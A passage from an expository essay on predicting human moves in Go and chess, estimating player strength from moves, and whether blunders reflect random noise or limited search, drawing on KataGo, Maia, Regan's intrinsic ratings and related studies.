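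| 3 dan | 49.7% | 6.0 | 53.4% |
| 6 dan | 54.0% | 4.7 | 56.5% |
| 9 dan | 56.3% | 4.0 | 57.8% |

Go models predict human moves about as accurately as chess models do, although Go has several times as many legal moves. Most of those moves are so obviously pointless that nobody considers them. As in chess, weak players are the hardest to predict.

In chess, earlier moves help most in predicting weak players, perhaps because those players react to whatever the opponent has just done. That explanation remains an open question, and the last column is relevant to it. In the Fox games, players at 16 kyu stayed closer to the previous move than players at 9 dan. The network's moves were too far from the previous move at both levels, and Hsueh and Ikeda note that it doesn't receive the preceding positions as input. They therefore raised the probability of moves near the last one and lowered the probability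 of distant moves. This added 6.8 percentage points to accuracy at 16 kyu but only 1.5 at 9 dan.

The pattern fits the idea that weaker players react more but doesn't prove it, because a player carrying out a local plan also tends to play nearby. Hsueh and Ikeda also tuned the correction on the games they used to test it, though to match the distances and not the accuracy.

They then tested whether the network plays at the rank it imitates. Set to 8 kyu, it faced GNU Go, an older program of about that strength. It won 82.5% of the games when it always played its most probable move, but only 28% when it chose moves at random according to its predicted probabilities. The 3 kyu and 2 dan settings showed the same pattern.

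Hsueh and Ikeda attribute the first result to a majority-vote effect, since the most popular move is often better than the one a typical player chooses. For the second, they suggest that the predicted probabilities are imperfect and that one terrible move can decide a game. They came close to even results by raising each probability to a power slightly above 1 and rescaling, which makes likely moves slightly more likely and unlikely moves less likely.

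This matters to an observer who wants to know how often an honest player makes a terrible move. If the network gives such moves too much probability, the observer will be too slow to suspect a deliberate loss. The games against GNU Go suggest that it does, but they don't prove it. A program that draws each move separately, without the plan a real player follows, may lose simply because its moves don't fit together.

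Other tests give similar accuracies. For Go, *Matilda* reports 52.3% for 5 and 6 dan amateurs on KGS and 53.5% for those at 7 dan and above. AlphaGo's first network scored about 57% on moves by similar players, eight years before KataGo's was released. The comparison is rough because the test positions were different, but there is no sign that newer methods made the predictions more accurate. AlphaGo's network received as input how recently each stone had been played, which may account for some of the gap.

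KataGo's human-trained network normally runs alongside the engine's ordinary one. In the release notes, the developers compare its output when used alone to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (*reading* means calculating ahead). They warn that, used this way, it will be less accurate for high-dan players, who do calculate. *Matilda* found that adding information from a search improved predictions for professionals but made no measurable difference for amateurs.

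A user can also let the human network steer KataGo's search towards humanlike moves. In one such setting, the network imitates a 9-dan player, and KataGo's developers describe the result as "possibly mildly-superhuman" but still partly human in style. This makes an interesting opponent, but it no longer predicts what a 9-dan player would do.

The network doesn't seem to have a successor. It is the only network trained on human games on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which also lists estimating a player's rank as a possible use. Development of the engine has continued, and KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026.

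### How professional play changed

The network needs the date because strong players' ideas about which moves are good change over time. One example is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner underneath an enemy stone at the start of the game. Professionals used to think that this gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board, but self-trained programs played it often. *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer's forum announcement of the network, describes a sharp change between 2017 and 2018 in how often the network predicts professionals would play this move.

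Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the wider change. They took more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they asked KataGo for its own choice and compared the winning chances after the two moves. Their quality score is

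quality = 100% − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human move)

so a player who gives up 3 percentage points of winning chance scores 97%. The researchers also allowed for differences between individual players, so that the arrival of a stronger generation would not by itself look like an improvement.

The quality of professional play changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose clearly. After 2016, professionals also tended to play new sequences earlier in the game. The researchers measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database.

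New moves also became better. Before the superhuman programs, they scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply added up, 0.6 points per move would come to 18 percentage points of winning chance.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why professionals improved. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has already reached a sequence that nobody has played before.

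A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes it likely. Scoring the moves with KataGo is also a problem, because professionals now train with programs like it. A player who learns to play the kinds of moves KataGo rates highly will score higher even where those ratings are wrong. Removing the moves that match KataGo's first choice solves only part of this problem, because a player can learn its general style without finding its first choice.

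The games used to train a human-move model can go out of date. A network trained only on games from before 2016 would assign a very low probability to a professional playing an early 3-3 invasion. An observer who relied on that network might take the move for a blunder, or even for a sign that the player wasn't trying. Players had the same goal in 2018 as in 2015, but their policy had changed because they had learned something about how to win.

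More recent professional games may also be easier to predict. *Matilda* reports that KataGo's human network matched 52.1% of professional moves from 2014 and 2015 but 55.5% of those from 2025, even though it had to treat the 2025 games as games from 2023. Hsueh and Ikeda found a smaller difference, from 55.5% for 2012 to 56.6% for 2022. Greater predictability is compatible with the increase in new moves, since a move that nobody played before 2016 can become standard within a few years.

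### Points that AlphaGo gave away

DeepMind trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by thirty. During the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, commentators noticed that AlphaGo sometimes gave up points for no obvious reason when it was ahead, and some called these moves mistakes. In 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in a game it had seemed to control comfortably.

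Suppose a player leads by 10 points and has two good moves. The first keeps the whole lead but leaves a fight unresolved, and wins 95% of the time. The second gives up 8 points to settle the fight, and wins 99% of the time. An observer has to assume a goal to tell which move is the mistake. The first is a small mistake if the player only wants to win, since it lowers the chance of winning by 4 percentage points, but if the player wants the largest possible margin, the second is a serious mistake that gives up several points on average.

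The timing of the lost points can help reveal that goal. A careless player who wanted a large margin would lose points at every stage of the game, but AlphaGo lost them mainly when it was ahead and could still win without them. Someone who assumed the wrong goal and treated each of these moves as a random error would miss the pattern.

Researchers studying human players must also choose whether to measure mistakes by winning chance or by points. Shin and colleagues use the winning chance a move loses. *Matilda* uses points when it checks whether its network's favourite move is sound, and counts the move as refuted if it loses at least one point of expected score. A professional's move that gives up two points to protect a lead could fail *Matilda*'s test but not count as a mistake under Shin and colleagues' measure.

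Engine developers also have to choose a goal. KataGo's search mainly rewards winning but adds a small reward for points, which discourages it from wasting them once the result is clear. Its developers needed the best possible score when they trained a network on a famously difficult Go problem from the 1700s, because the solution was the line with the best result in points. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that they adjusted komi in each starting position to the value KataGo estimated to be fair at that moment. A single point could then decide the game, so a program trying to win also had to play for points.

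### Two stones against KataGo

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, won his two-stone match against KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Two stones are worth about 18 points, so the match gives a rough measure of the gap between the best human play and the engine that researchers use as their reference.

According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves and the third by 11.5 points after 221. He therefore lost about 14 points of his head start in the second game and 7 in the third, an average of roughly a tenth of a point or less per move he played. The losses were probably concentrated in a few difficult positions, but by this measure a typical move by the world's best player is nearly as good as the engine's.

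In the first game, his estimated winning chance had passed 99% when he made a critical error in the lower right corner, and he eventually resigned. He was due a bonus of 50 million won, about $36,000, for each win, so there is no reason to think he wanted to lose.

At the start of the third game, KataGo gave Shin Jinseo a 99% chance of winning. That would be about right if both sides then played at KataGo's level, but one side was being played by a human. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports that before the match he had put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10%. An observer who used the engine's 99% as Shin's expected result would misjudge which risks were worth taking.

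He played with his own limits in mind. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that, in the second game, he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He said he had often wanted to attack but held back. Midway through the game he finally cut a large white group in two, although KataGo calculated that starting a fight lowered his chance of winning. He said he wouldn't have done it if he had been short of time.

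The conditions favoured him in other ways too. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours for each game, followed by 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and couldn't calculate during his turns. He told reporters that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. A strong human who gives a handicap often sets traps that a perfect opponent would avoid, because the weaker player may fall into them. KataGo's normal search models its opponent as about equally strong, so it assigns little value to such traps. The match may therefore understate the difference in skill, and he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

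## Can a player's strength be read from the moves?

A human-move model that takes a rating as input gives the probability of each move for a player of that rating. An observer who doesn't know the rating can estimate it by finding the one that makes the player's actual moves most probable. Statisticians call the probability of the observed moves at a given rating the *likelihood* of that rating.

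Suppose a player belongs to either a weaker or a stronger group, and the observer has seen three moves:

| Move | Probability at the weaker level | Probability at the stronger level | Stronger ÷ weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.006 | 0.0169 | 2.8 |

If the moves are independent, the observer can multiply the probabilities in each column. The three moves together are about 2.8 times as likely from the stronger player, so an observer who started with even odds should put the probability of the stronger level at 74%. If only one player in five belonged to the stronger group, the same moves would raise the probability from 20% to 41%. The second move is more likely from the weaker player, but strong players often make such moves.

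Game results also reveal strength, but more slowly than moves do. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, points out that a professional may play only 50 games in a year, a small sample of results. At about 30 important decisions per game, those games contain some 1,500.

### Scoring moves with an engine

The earliest methods calculated the probabilities from an engine's evaluations, which chess engines express in pawns. Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan (2009), in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, had the engine Toga II evaluate the ten best moves in each position. They assumed that a player chooses each of these with a probability proportional to

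(d + 0.1)^(−skill)

where d is how many pawns worse the move is than the best one. At a skill of 0, the player picks among the ten moves at random, and higher values favour the better moves. The researchers gave every level of skill the same prior probability and applied Bayes' rule after each move.

The test used games between players with nearly equal ratings. Estimated skill rose steadily, from 1.07 for players rated 2100 to 1.32 for those rated 2700. By this formula, a player rated 2100 chooses a move half a pawn worse than the best about 15% as often as the best move, and a player rated 2700 about 9% as often. The difference is small, so the method needs many moves. Even with about 30,000 moves from players rated 2600 and 14,000 from players rated 2700, the 95% ranges for the two groups' estimated skill overlapped.

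In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) replaced the single measure of skill with two. *Sensitivity*, s, measures how well a player notices small differences between moves, and a smaller s means the player notices them better. *Consistency*, c, measures how reliably the player avoids poor moves, and a larger c is better. They used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 moves in each position.

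The calculation has three steps. The first measures how much worse a move is than the best one. The researchers had found, from more than 150,000 games, that players make larger errors when either side is ahead, so they shrank differences in value in such positions. In a level position, a move d pawns worse than the best has a scaled error of

δ = ln(1 + d)

The second step turns this error into a number between 0 and 1, which equals 1 for the best move:

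y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

The third step turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(move) = P(best move)^(1/y)

The probability of the best move is whatever makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If c were 1 and the probabilities were proportional to y, this would be the Boltzmann model with β = 1/s. Regan and Haworth found that raising the best move's probability to a power gave better results.

Suppose a level position has three reasonable moves: the best, one that is 0.2 pawns worse and one that is a full pawn worse. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted for players rated 2700 and 1600, the formula gives:

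| Move | Rated 2700 (s = 0.078, c = 0.503) | Rated 1600 (s = 0.165, c = 0.431) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 74% | 65% |
| 0.2 pawns worse | 25% | 29% |
| 1 pawn worse | 0.3% | 6% |

The stronger player is only 1.15 times as likely as the weaker one to play the best move, while the weaker player is about 24 times as likely to make the one-pawn mistake. In positions like this, it would take about 23 best moves to cancel the evidence of one such mistake.

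To fit s and c, the researchers used tournament games between players whose ratings were close to the same round number, from 1600 to 2700. They left out the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions where one side led by more than three pawns.

Regan and Haworth chose values that made the model's predicted percentages match how often players made the corresponding choices. They had tried the more obvious method, choosing the values that made the observed moves most likely, but the fitted model badly mispredicted the players' average error and how often they chose the engine's first move. A correct formula fitted this way to thousands of moves would get these averages roughly right, so their formula probably isn't an exact description of how people choose.

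The 2011 paper gives no error bars, but Regan's 2012 draft does. It first calculates the average error that a player with a given s and c would make on a fixed set of world championship games. It then converts that error, in scaled pawns per move, into a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

For games from 2006 to 2009, this gives:

| Players' rating | s | c | Rating estimated from moves | 95% range | Moves |
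|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 2690 | 2632–2748 | 7,032 |
| 2600 | 0.092 | 0.523 | 2611 | 2553–2668 | 7,807 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 2422 | 2381–2464 | 20,277 |
| 2200 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 2213 | 2153–2274 | 11,386 |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 1909 | 1830–1989 | 9,471 |
| 1800 | 0.146 | 0.442 | 1785 | 1723–1848 | 15,930 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 1561 | 1470–1651 | 9,050 |

These ranges are 1.4 times as wide as the formula alone gives, because Regan's early tests suggested that the formula's ranges were too narrow. The close agreement from 2200 upwards is partly expected, since he used those groups to set the conversion formula. The lower groups are a fairer test, and among them the method underestimated players rated 2000 by about 90 points.

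In another test, on games from 1976–1979, the estimates for players rated 2300 to 2600 were all within 60 points of their ratings. Regan and Haworth conclude that ratings had hardly inflated since then, which game results alone can't show.

The engine was a weak point. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka, at the depth they used, played at about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players in their data. When one of those players found a better move than the engine did, the method could count it as a mistake.

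### Training a network to rank players

Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network to estimate strength without using an engine to judge the moves. The network takes a position and a move and produces a strength score. A player's score is the average over their moves.

The researchers used 45,000 Go games from each of 11 ranks on the Fox server, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan. At each training step, they drew seven moves from every rank and adjusted the network so that the average scores followed the order of the ranks. To estimate the rank of an unknown set of games, they compared its average score with a typical score for each rank and chose the nearest.

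The network identified the right rank more than 80% of the time with 15 games and 97.5% of the time with 100. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict a player's rank from each individual move, was right only 49% of the time with 100 games. For chess players, grouped into eight 200-point rating bands, the new method needed 26 games to pass 80%.

In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025), Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues ran the released network on their own test games. With 15 Go games, they measured 78% on one test set and 81% on another, which supports the original figure.

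The network can also identify ranks missing from its training data. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on games from 9 dan and 3–5 kyu players, it still exceeded 80% accuracy across all 11 ranks, though it needed 38 games to do so. Some of its errors may come from inaccurate rank labels. New players on Fox can't start above 3 dan, so many players at that rank are stronger than their label suggests, and the network's accuracy there is below average.

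Moves that people rarely make were harder to score. Chen and colleagues trained a second version with an extra, lowest rank made up of random legal moves. The two versions estimated human ranks equally well, but when the researchers used them to guide a program's search, only the version trained with random moves could adjust the program's strength properly. Without such examples, a network's score for a very strange move may be unreliable, and some moves played to lose on purpose could be that strange.

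Kuboki and colleagues improved on these results by using the likelihoods again. They used KataGo's human-trained network at ten rank settings for Go, and the nine original Maia networks for chess. For each setting or network, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the player's moves. In the three-move example at the start of this section, that mean would be 0.18 for the weaker level and 0.26 for the stronger. They combined these means with Chen and colleagues' strength score and an engine's estimate of how much each move lost. With 15 games, accuracy rose to 87.5% in Go and 81.5% in chess.

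Combining two models' probabilities gave more accurate estimates of strength than using either model alone. With 20 chess games, accuracy was 28% with the 1100 Maia network, 24% with the 1200 network, and 35% with both. Kuboki and colleagues suggest that combining them reduces random variation. Another likely reason is that a single model's probabilities depend on how predictable the positions were as well as on who was playing. Comparing two models removes some of the effect of predictability, as the ratio does in the worked example.

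A model of weaker players can distinguish strong players better than a model closer to their level. In Go, models of 2 kyu and 1 dan players separated 8 dan from 9 dan players better than models of 5 and 7 dan players did. The stronger models assigned about the same probability to both groups' moves, while the weaker models assigned clearly lower probability to the 9 dan players' moves than to the 8 dan players'.

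Removing the engine's assessment of each mistake barely changed accuracy. With 20 games, accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.9% in Go and from 86.2% to 85.0% in chess. But Kuboki and colleagues used only simple summaries of the errors, while Regan and Haworth's model accounts for the other moves available.

### Ratings inside a move predictor

Both of those methods learned from games labelled with the players' strength. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a network would learn to estimate strength without labels. He trained small language models only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models received no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

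Karvonen then trained a probe to tell from a network's internal numbers whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. On his larger network, the probe was right 90.5% of the time. On an untrained version of the same network, with random parameters, it was right 69.3% of the time. The untrained network is the right baseline because its internal numbers still preserve some information about the moves. The extra 21 points suggest that the network learned to estimate skill because this helped it predict the next move.

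The test is easier than it may appear because it leaves out players rated between 1550 and 2050, and most of the games were played by people rated between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen instead trained a probe to estimate the rating, its estimates were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

To find out whether the network's skill estimate affects its moves, he identified a pattern in its internal numbers that separates strong play from weak play. Adding this pattern raised the larger network's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%.

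The gain was much larger when games started after 20 random moves. In those games, adding the pattern raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests this may be because random moves look like weak play, so the network goes on to predict a weak player's moves. An observer could similarly underestimate a strong player who has taken over someone else's bad position.

### From a group to one person

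In the tests described so far, the games in each sample came from different players of the same rank. Kuboki and colleagues also tried samples of 15 games by a single player:

| Method | Accuracy with mixed players | Accuracy with one player |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Go | 81.3% | 61.1% |
| Kuboki and colleagues, Go | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, chess | 67.7% | 50.8% |
| Kuboki and colleagues, chess | 78.1% | 60.4% |

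Mixing players averages out their individual strengths and weaknesses. It also places the average rating near the middle of the band, while a single player may be close to the edge. For example, if a player is rated 1610, an estimate only 11 points too low puts them in the wrong band. Most errors for individuals were small, and Kuboki and colleagues' method was within one rank about 97% of the time in both games.

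Regan's method has the same difficulty with individuals. He applied it to the 31 players at the 2011 Canadian Open with national ratings of at least 2400. The estimates averaged 2558, close to the players' average rating of 2516, but individual estimates ran from 1939 to 2963. Regan was one of the players, and his 356 moves gave an estimate of 2525 with a 95% range of 2242 to 2809, which spans strengths from national master to world champion.

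Players of similar strength play differently, which makes their ratings harder to estimate but also makes it possible to recognise them individually. Monroe and colleagues cite 2021 research led by Reid McIlroy-Young that reliably identified individual players from a few games.

A few games can be enough to identify a player. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with a separate move model, and the right player's model gives their moves probabilities that are 5% higher on average than any other model does, such as 0.42 instead of 0.40. With 30 useful moves per game, five games make the right player about 1,500 times as likely as any one of the others. That raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 60%, and ten games raise it above 99.9%. Real players' moves aren't independent, so identifying them would take more games.

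To build a model of one player, researchers can take a network trained on many players and train it further on that person's games. *Matilda* reports a 4 to 5 point gain in accuracy for players with at least 5,000 games. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, used the same approach to make 14 models of individual top players from their online games. He started from a network already trained on 26 million games by players rated 2200 or higher.

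Few people have played 5,000 recorded games. Maia4All (2025) needs fewer because it first learns a set of prototype players. A second network then uses a new player's games to choose a starting description of that player, so the model doesn't have to learn everything about them from those games. According to Badanin, it can work with as few as 20 games, though that doesn't mean it predicts as well as a model trained on thousands.

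A model of an individual player would help an observer interpret a losing move. A model of top professionals estimates how often players at Lee Sedol's level miss a certain kind of move, but a model of Lee himself could estimate how often he misses it.

### Short games, easy positions and lack of effort

A single game is usually weak evidence of a player's exact strength. From one game, Kuboki and colleagues identified the right rank 37.5% of the time in Go and 32.2% in chess. Regan had 133 moves to analyse for Mongredien, who faced the American master Paul Morphy in 1859, and estimated a rating of 1194, with a 95% range from 302 to 2086.

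Even a large number of moves may provide little evidence of a player's strength if the positions were easy. When players at every level would make the same obvious recapture, seeing it doesn't change the odds that a player is strong. At the start of a Go game, Chen and colleagues' network gives nearly the same score to all ranks, probably because weaker players can memorise strong players' openings.

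Average error can be especially misleading, because it also depends on how difficult the game was. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (Regan, Macieja and Haworth, 2011) gives this as a reason to use the fuller model, which takes the available alternatives into account. But for games 10 to 29 of the world championship match that began in 1984, even that model estimated ratings of 2957 for Anatoly Karpov and 3042 for Garry Kasparov, far above their official ratings of 2705 and 2715. Those games had only about 21 analysed moves per player, compared with 33 in the first nine games, so one possible reason is that the players faced few hard decisions.

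The estimates also depend on the opponent. In a first analysis of the Canadian Open, Regan and colleagues found that the estimates were lower when based only on games against opponents with international ratings of at least 2400. Strong opponents set harder problems, and the model doesn't account for a player's skill at setting them.

Time pressure can make a player look weaker within a single game. Regan and colleagues found that in tournaments where players receive more time after completing 40 moves, errors rise sharply as move 40 approaches and fall just after it. A model fitted to slow tournament games would therefore probably underestimate someone playing blitz.

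A more basic problem is that a strong player who is tired or not trying hard may play like a weaker one. Di Fatta and colleagues looked at 602 games between players rated about 2400 and estimated each player's skill from that one game. The losers averaged 1.15, about the level of players rated between 2200 and 2300 in the earlier test. The winners averaged 1.230 and players who drew averaged 1.234. They suggest that winners scored slightly lower than players who drew because a player who is well ahead can choose safe moves and has less reason to look for the best one. This is plausible, but the difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

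Suppose a tired player rated 2700 chooses moves with the same probabilities as a fresh player rated 1600. Both would make the one-pawn mistake in the earlier example 6% of the time, and we couldn't tell them apart from their moves, however many we saw. A rating based on other games would show that the first player is normally much stronger, but it wouldn't show whether the drop came from fatigue, carelessness or a wish to lose.

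The moves often can't even show that a player was below their usual level. In 1971, Bent Larsen, rated 2660, played Bobby Fischer in a qualifying match for the world championship. Regan's method puts Larsen's play at 2187, nearly 500 points below his rating. But the estimate is based on only 181 moves, and its 95% range, from 1606 to 2768, includes his rating.

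## Are mistakes random, or do they come from limited search?

A chess player takes a pawn and loses a rook four moves later. The Boltzmann model treats the capture as a random error. The player may instead have looked only two moves ahead and seen that the capture won a pawn. In that case the choice was sensible, because the capture was the best move at that depth.

If mistakes are random, players should overlook the loss of a rook equally often whether it comes on the next move or ten moves later, but if they stop searching too soon, they should overlook the distant loss far more often.

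They also disagree about what a losing move reveals. Suppose the player has only two moves, the capture and a quiet move that keeps the game level. A player who stops searching early takes the pawn 80% of the time when trying to win, but only 20% of the time when trying to lose, because winning a pawn looks like a step in the wrong direction. A player who searches far enough to see the lost rook takes the pawn 2% of the time when trying to win and 98% when trying to lose. An observer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the player stops early would calculate:

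P(capture, if the player wants to win) = 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566

P(capture, if the player wants to lose) = 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.434

So a player who wants to win is slightly more likely to make the losing move than one who wants to lose. This can't happen in the Boltzmann model, where the worst move is always evidence that the player wants to lose.

### Where endgame mistakes fall

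A fair test of the two accounts requires the correct value of every move, which engines only estimate. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, instead used *tablebases*, which list the result with best play for every chess position with at most six pieces. These results are exact because computers work backwards from positions where the game is over.

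The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They collected 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments between top players. They left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse.

Their main measure of difficulty is the *blunder potential* of a position, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. Someone who moved at random would blunder at exactly this rate. Real players did much better, and a formula with one adjustable number fitted their blunder rates well. If a position has n legal moves, of which b are blunders, and the player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

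blunder rate = b ÷ (c × (n − b) + b)

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. With those values, the formula gives:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

If all blunders are equally bad, this is the Boltzmann formula with only two values, one for sound moves and one for blunders. So the noise account describes endgame mistakes rather well on average.

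The position affected the blunder rate more than the player's rating or remaining time did. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, adding 0.2 to the blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than lowering a player's rating by 600 points did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Amateurs with over a minute left, but in positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher, blundered more often than those with 8 to 12 seconds left.

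Anderson and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict whether a player would blunder, using 600,000 amateur decisions of which half were blunders:

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All of these together | 75% |

A player rated 1800 still nearly always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. Ratings also predicted blunders better when the researchers compared players facing the same position. In 25 positions with over 500 blunders each, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

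People are not especially good at judging where others will go wrong. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of endgame positions and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. A spectator who finds a champion's mistake suspicious may be underestimating how hard the position was.

### What the noise account misses

If mistakes were random errors around the correct values of moves, players should blunder about equally often in two positions with the same number of sound moves and the same number of blunders. Anderson and colleagues tested this by looking at the opponent's replies to a blunder, of which many may punish it or only one. A blunder that only one reply punishes is harder to recognise, so a player with a limited search should make it more often.

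The researchers compared positions with equal counts of sound moves and blunders. Information about the opponent's possible replies still predicted who would blunder with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be partly because some blunders lose a whole point and others half a point, a difference the counts don't reflect. But in positions with only one sound move, players blundered more when their blunders were hard to punish, as the search account predicts.

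Two other results fit that account less well. In positions with only one blunder, the relationship was reversed, and the researchers could not explain why. Looking further ahead than the opponent's reply also did not improve the predictions, though simple counts of replies may be too crude to show what a deeper search would find.

The result hardest to explain as random noise comes from positions that thousands of amateurs had faced. Stronger players blundered less often in most of these positions, but they blundered *more* often than weaker players in several of the most common ones. In these examples, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win could not have been a sacrifice for a later gain.

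If stronger players differ only in having a higher β, the Boltzmann model can't account for positions where they err more often than weaker players, but a model of limited search can. A move may look bad to someone who sees one move ahead, good to someone who sees three, and bad again to someone who sees five, so a beginner avoids it and a stronger amateur plays it. Stronger players may instead have learned a rule that usually wins but fails in that position. In either case, the player chose a move that looked better than it was, rather than slipping at random.

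### Blunders in whole games

Endgames with six pieces are a small part of chess. In the paper that introduced Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied blunders in whole games. They estimated winning chances from Stockfish's evaluations and defined a blunder as a move that lowered the player's chance by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, then tested it on equal numbers of each.

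The network predicted blunders with 67.7% accuracy from the position alone. Adding the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation raised its accuracy to 71.7%. So in ordinary positions, too, much of the risk of a mistake is predictable from the position.

For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the researchers also predicted whether over 10% of the players would blunder. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. They suggest that this task is easier than predicting individual blunders because grouping many decisions reduces noise. Random noise may adequately describe the remaining uncertainty about which players will blunder in a dangerous position.

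McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also used their move-prediction networks to predict blunders, but the networks trained specifically on blunders did far better. So the best available model for predicting people's moves can still be poor at predicting how likely they are to blunder.

### Mistakes by players who are ahead

Players also make larger errors, measured in pawns, when either side is ahead, so the size of the noise depends on the score. Regan and Haworth's rating method allows for this. Regan, Biswas and Zhou examined the pattern in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (2014), using about 700,000 moves from tournaments held between 2010 and 2012. They found that it was similar at every skill level and roughly half as strong in games between engines.

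One explanation is that people often judge a difference relative to the total, so half a pawn may feel smaller to a player who is already winning by three. The other is that these players are behaving rationally, because half a pawn matters less when the game is nearly won. Regan and colleagues fitted a curve for the average score from each evaluation. On that curve, losing half a pawn lowers the expected score by about 9 percentage points in a level position, but by less than 4 from a three-pawn lead.

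To separate the explanations, the researchers used games in which one player was rated at least 150 points higher than the other. The stronger player in such a game has even chances when Stockfish puts them about a pawn behind. If players take more risks where errors matter less, the evaluation at which they make the smallest errors should also shift by about a pawn, but it stayed at zero. This favours the perception explanation, though the researchers had too little data to say much about lower-rated players who were behind.

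If players who are ahead make mistakes because they misjudge differences in value, a Boltzmann model with one β and values measured in pawns will underestimate how often players who are well ahead give up part of their advantage. An observer who knows only that a champion made a two-pawn mistake should therefore want to know how many pawns ahead the champion was.

Regan and colleagues also found that, at the same engine evaluation, players scored 2 to 3 percentage points less when it was their turn to move than when it was their opponent's. They attribute this to whoever moves next having the first chance to blunder. In games between engines, which rarely blunder, the difference almost disappeared.

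People may also cope with limited search by choosing positions that need less of it. Regan and colleagues studied tournaments from 2005 to 2008 in which people could consult engines but chose the moves themselves. These teams reached more positions where one move was clearly best than engines playing alone did. Preferring such positions makes sense if searching takes effort, and Shin Jinseo did something similar when he settled a quarter of the board early against KataGo.

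### Inferring a hidden budget

If mistakes come from limited search, an observer could try to infer the limit from the moves. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives a method for estimating an agent's goal and its inference budget together.

They illustrate the need for it with a maze. An agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when the routes to both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent fails to find it and goes to the blue star. An observer who assumes perfect planning can't explain both choices with any fixed pair of rewards. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change either, because it depends only on how good each option is, and that hasn't changed.

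The method assumes that the agent has a reward function with unknown numbers, such as how much it values each star. It also assumes that the agent has a hidden computation budget for each decision, drawn from a distribution specific to that agent or to a group of similar agents. The budget limits how long the agent can run an *anytime algorithm*, a procedure that can stop at any point and still return an answer. Tree search is one example, since it always has a best move so far.

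The observer doesn't see the budget, so the model adds up the possibilities:

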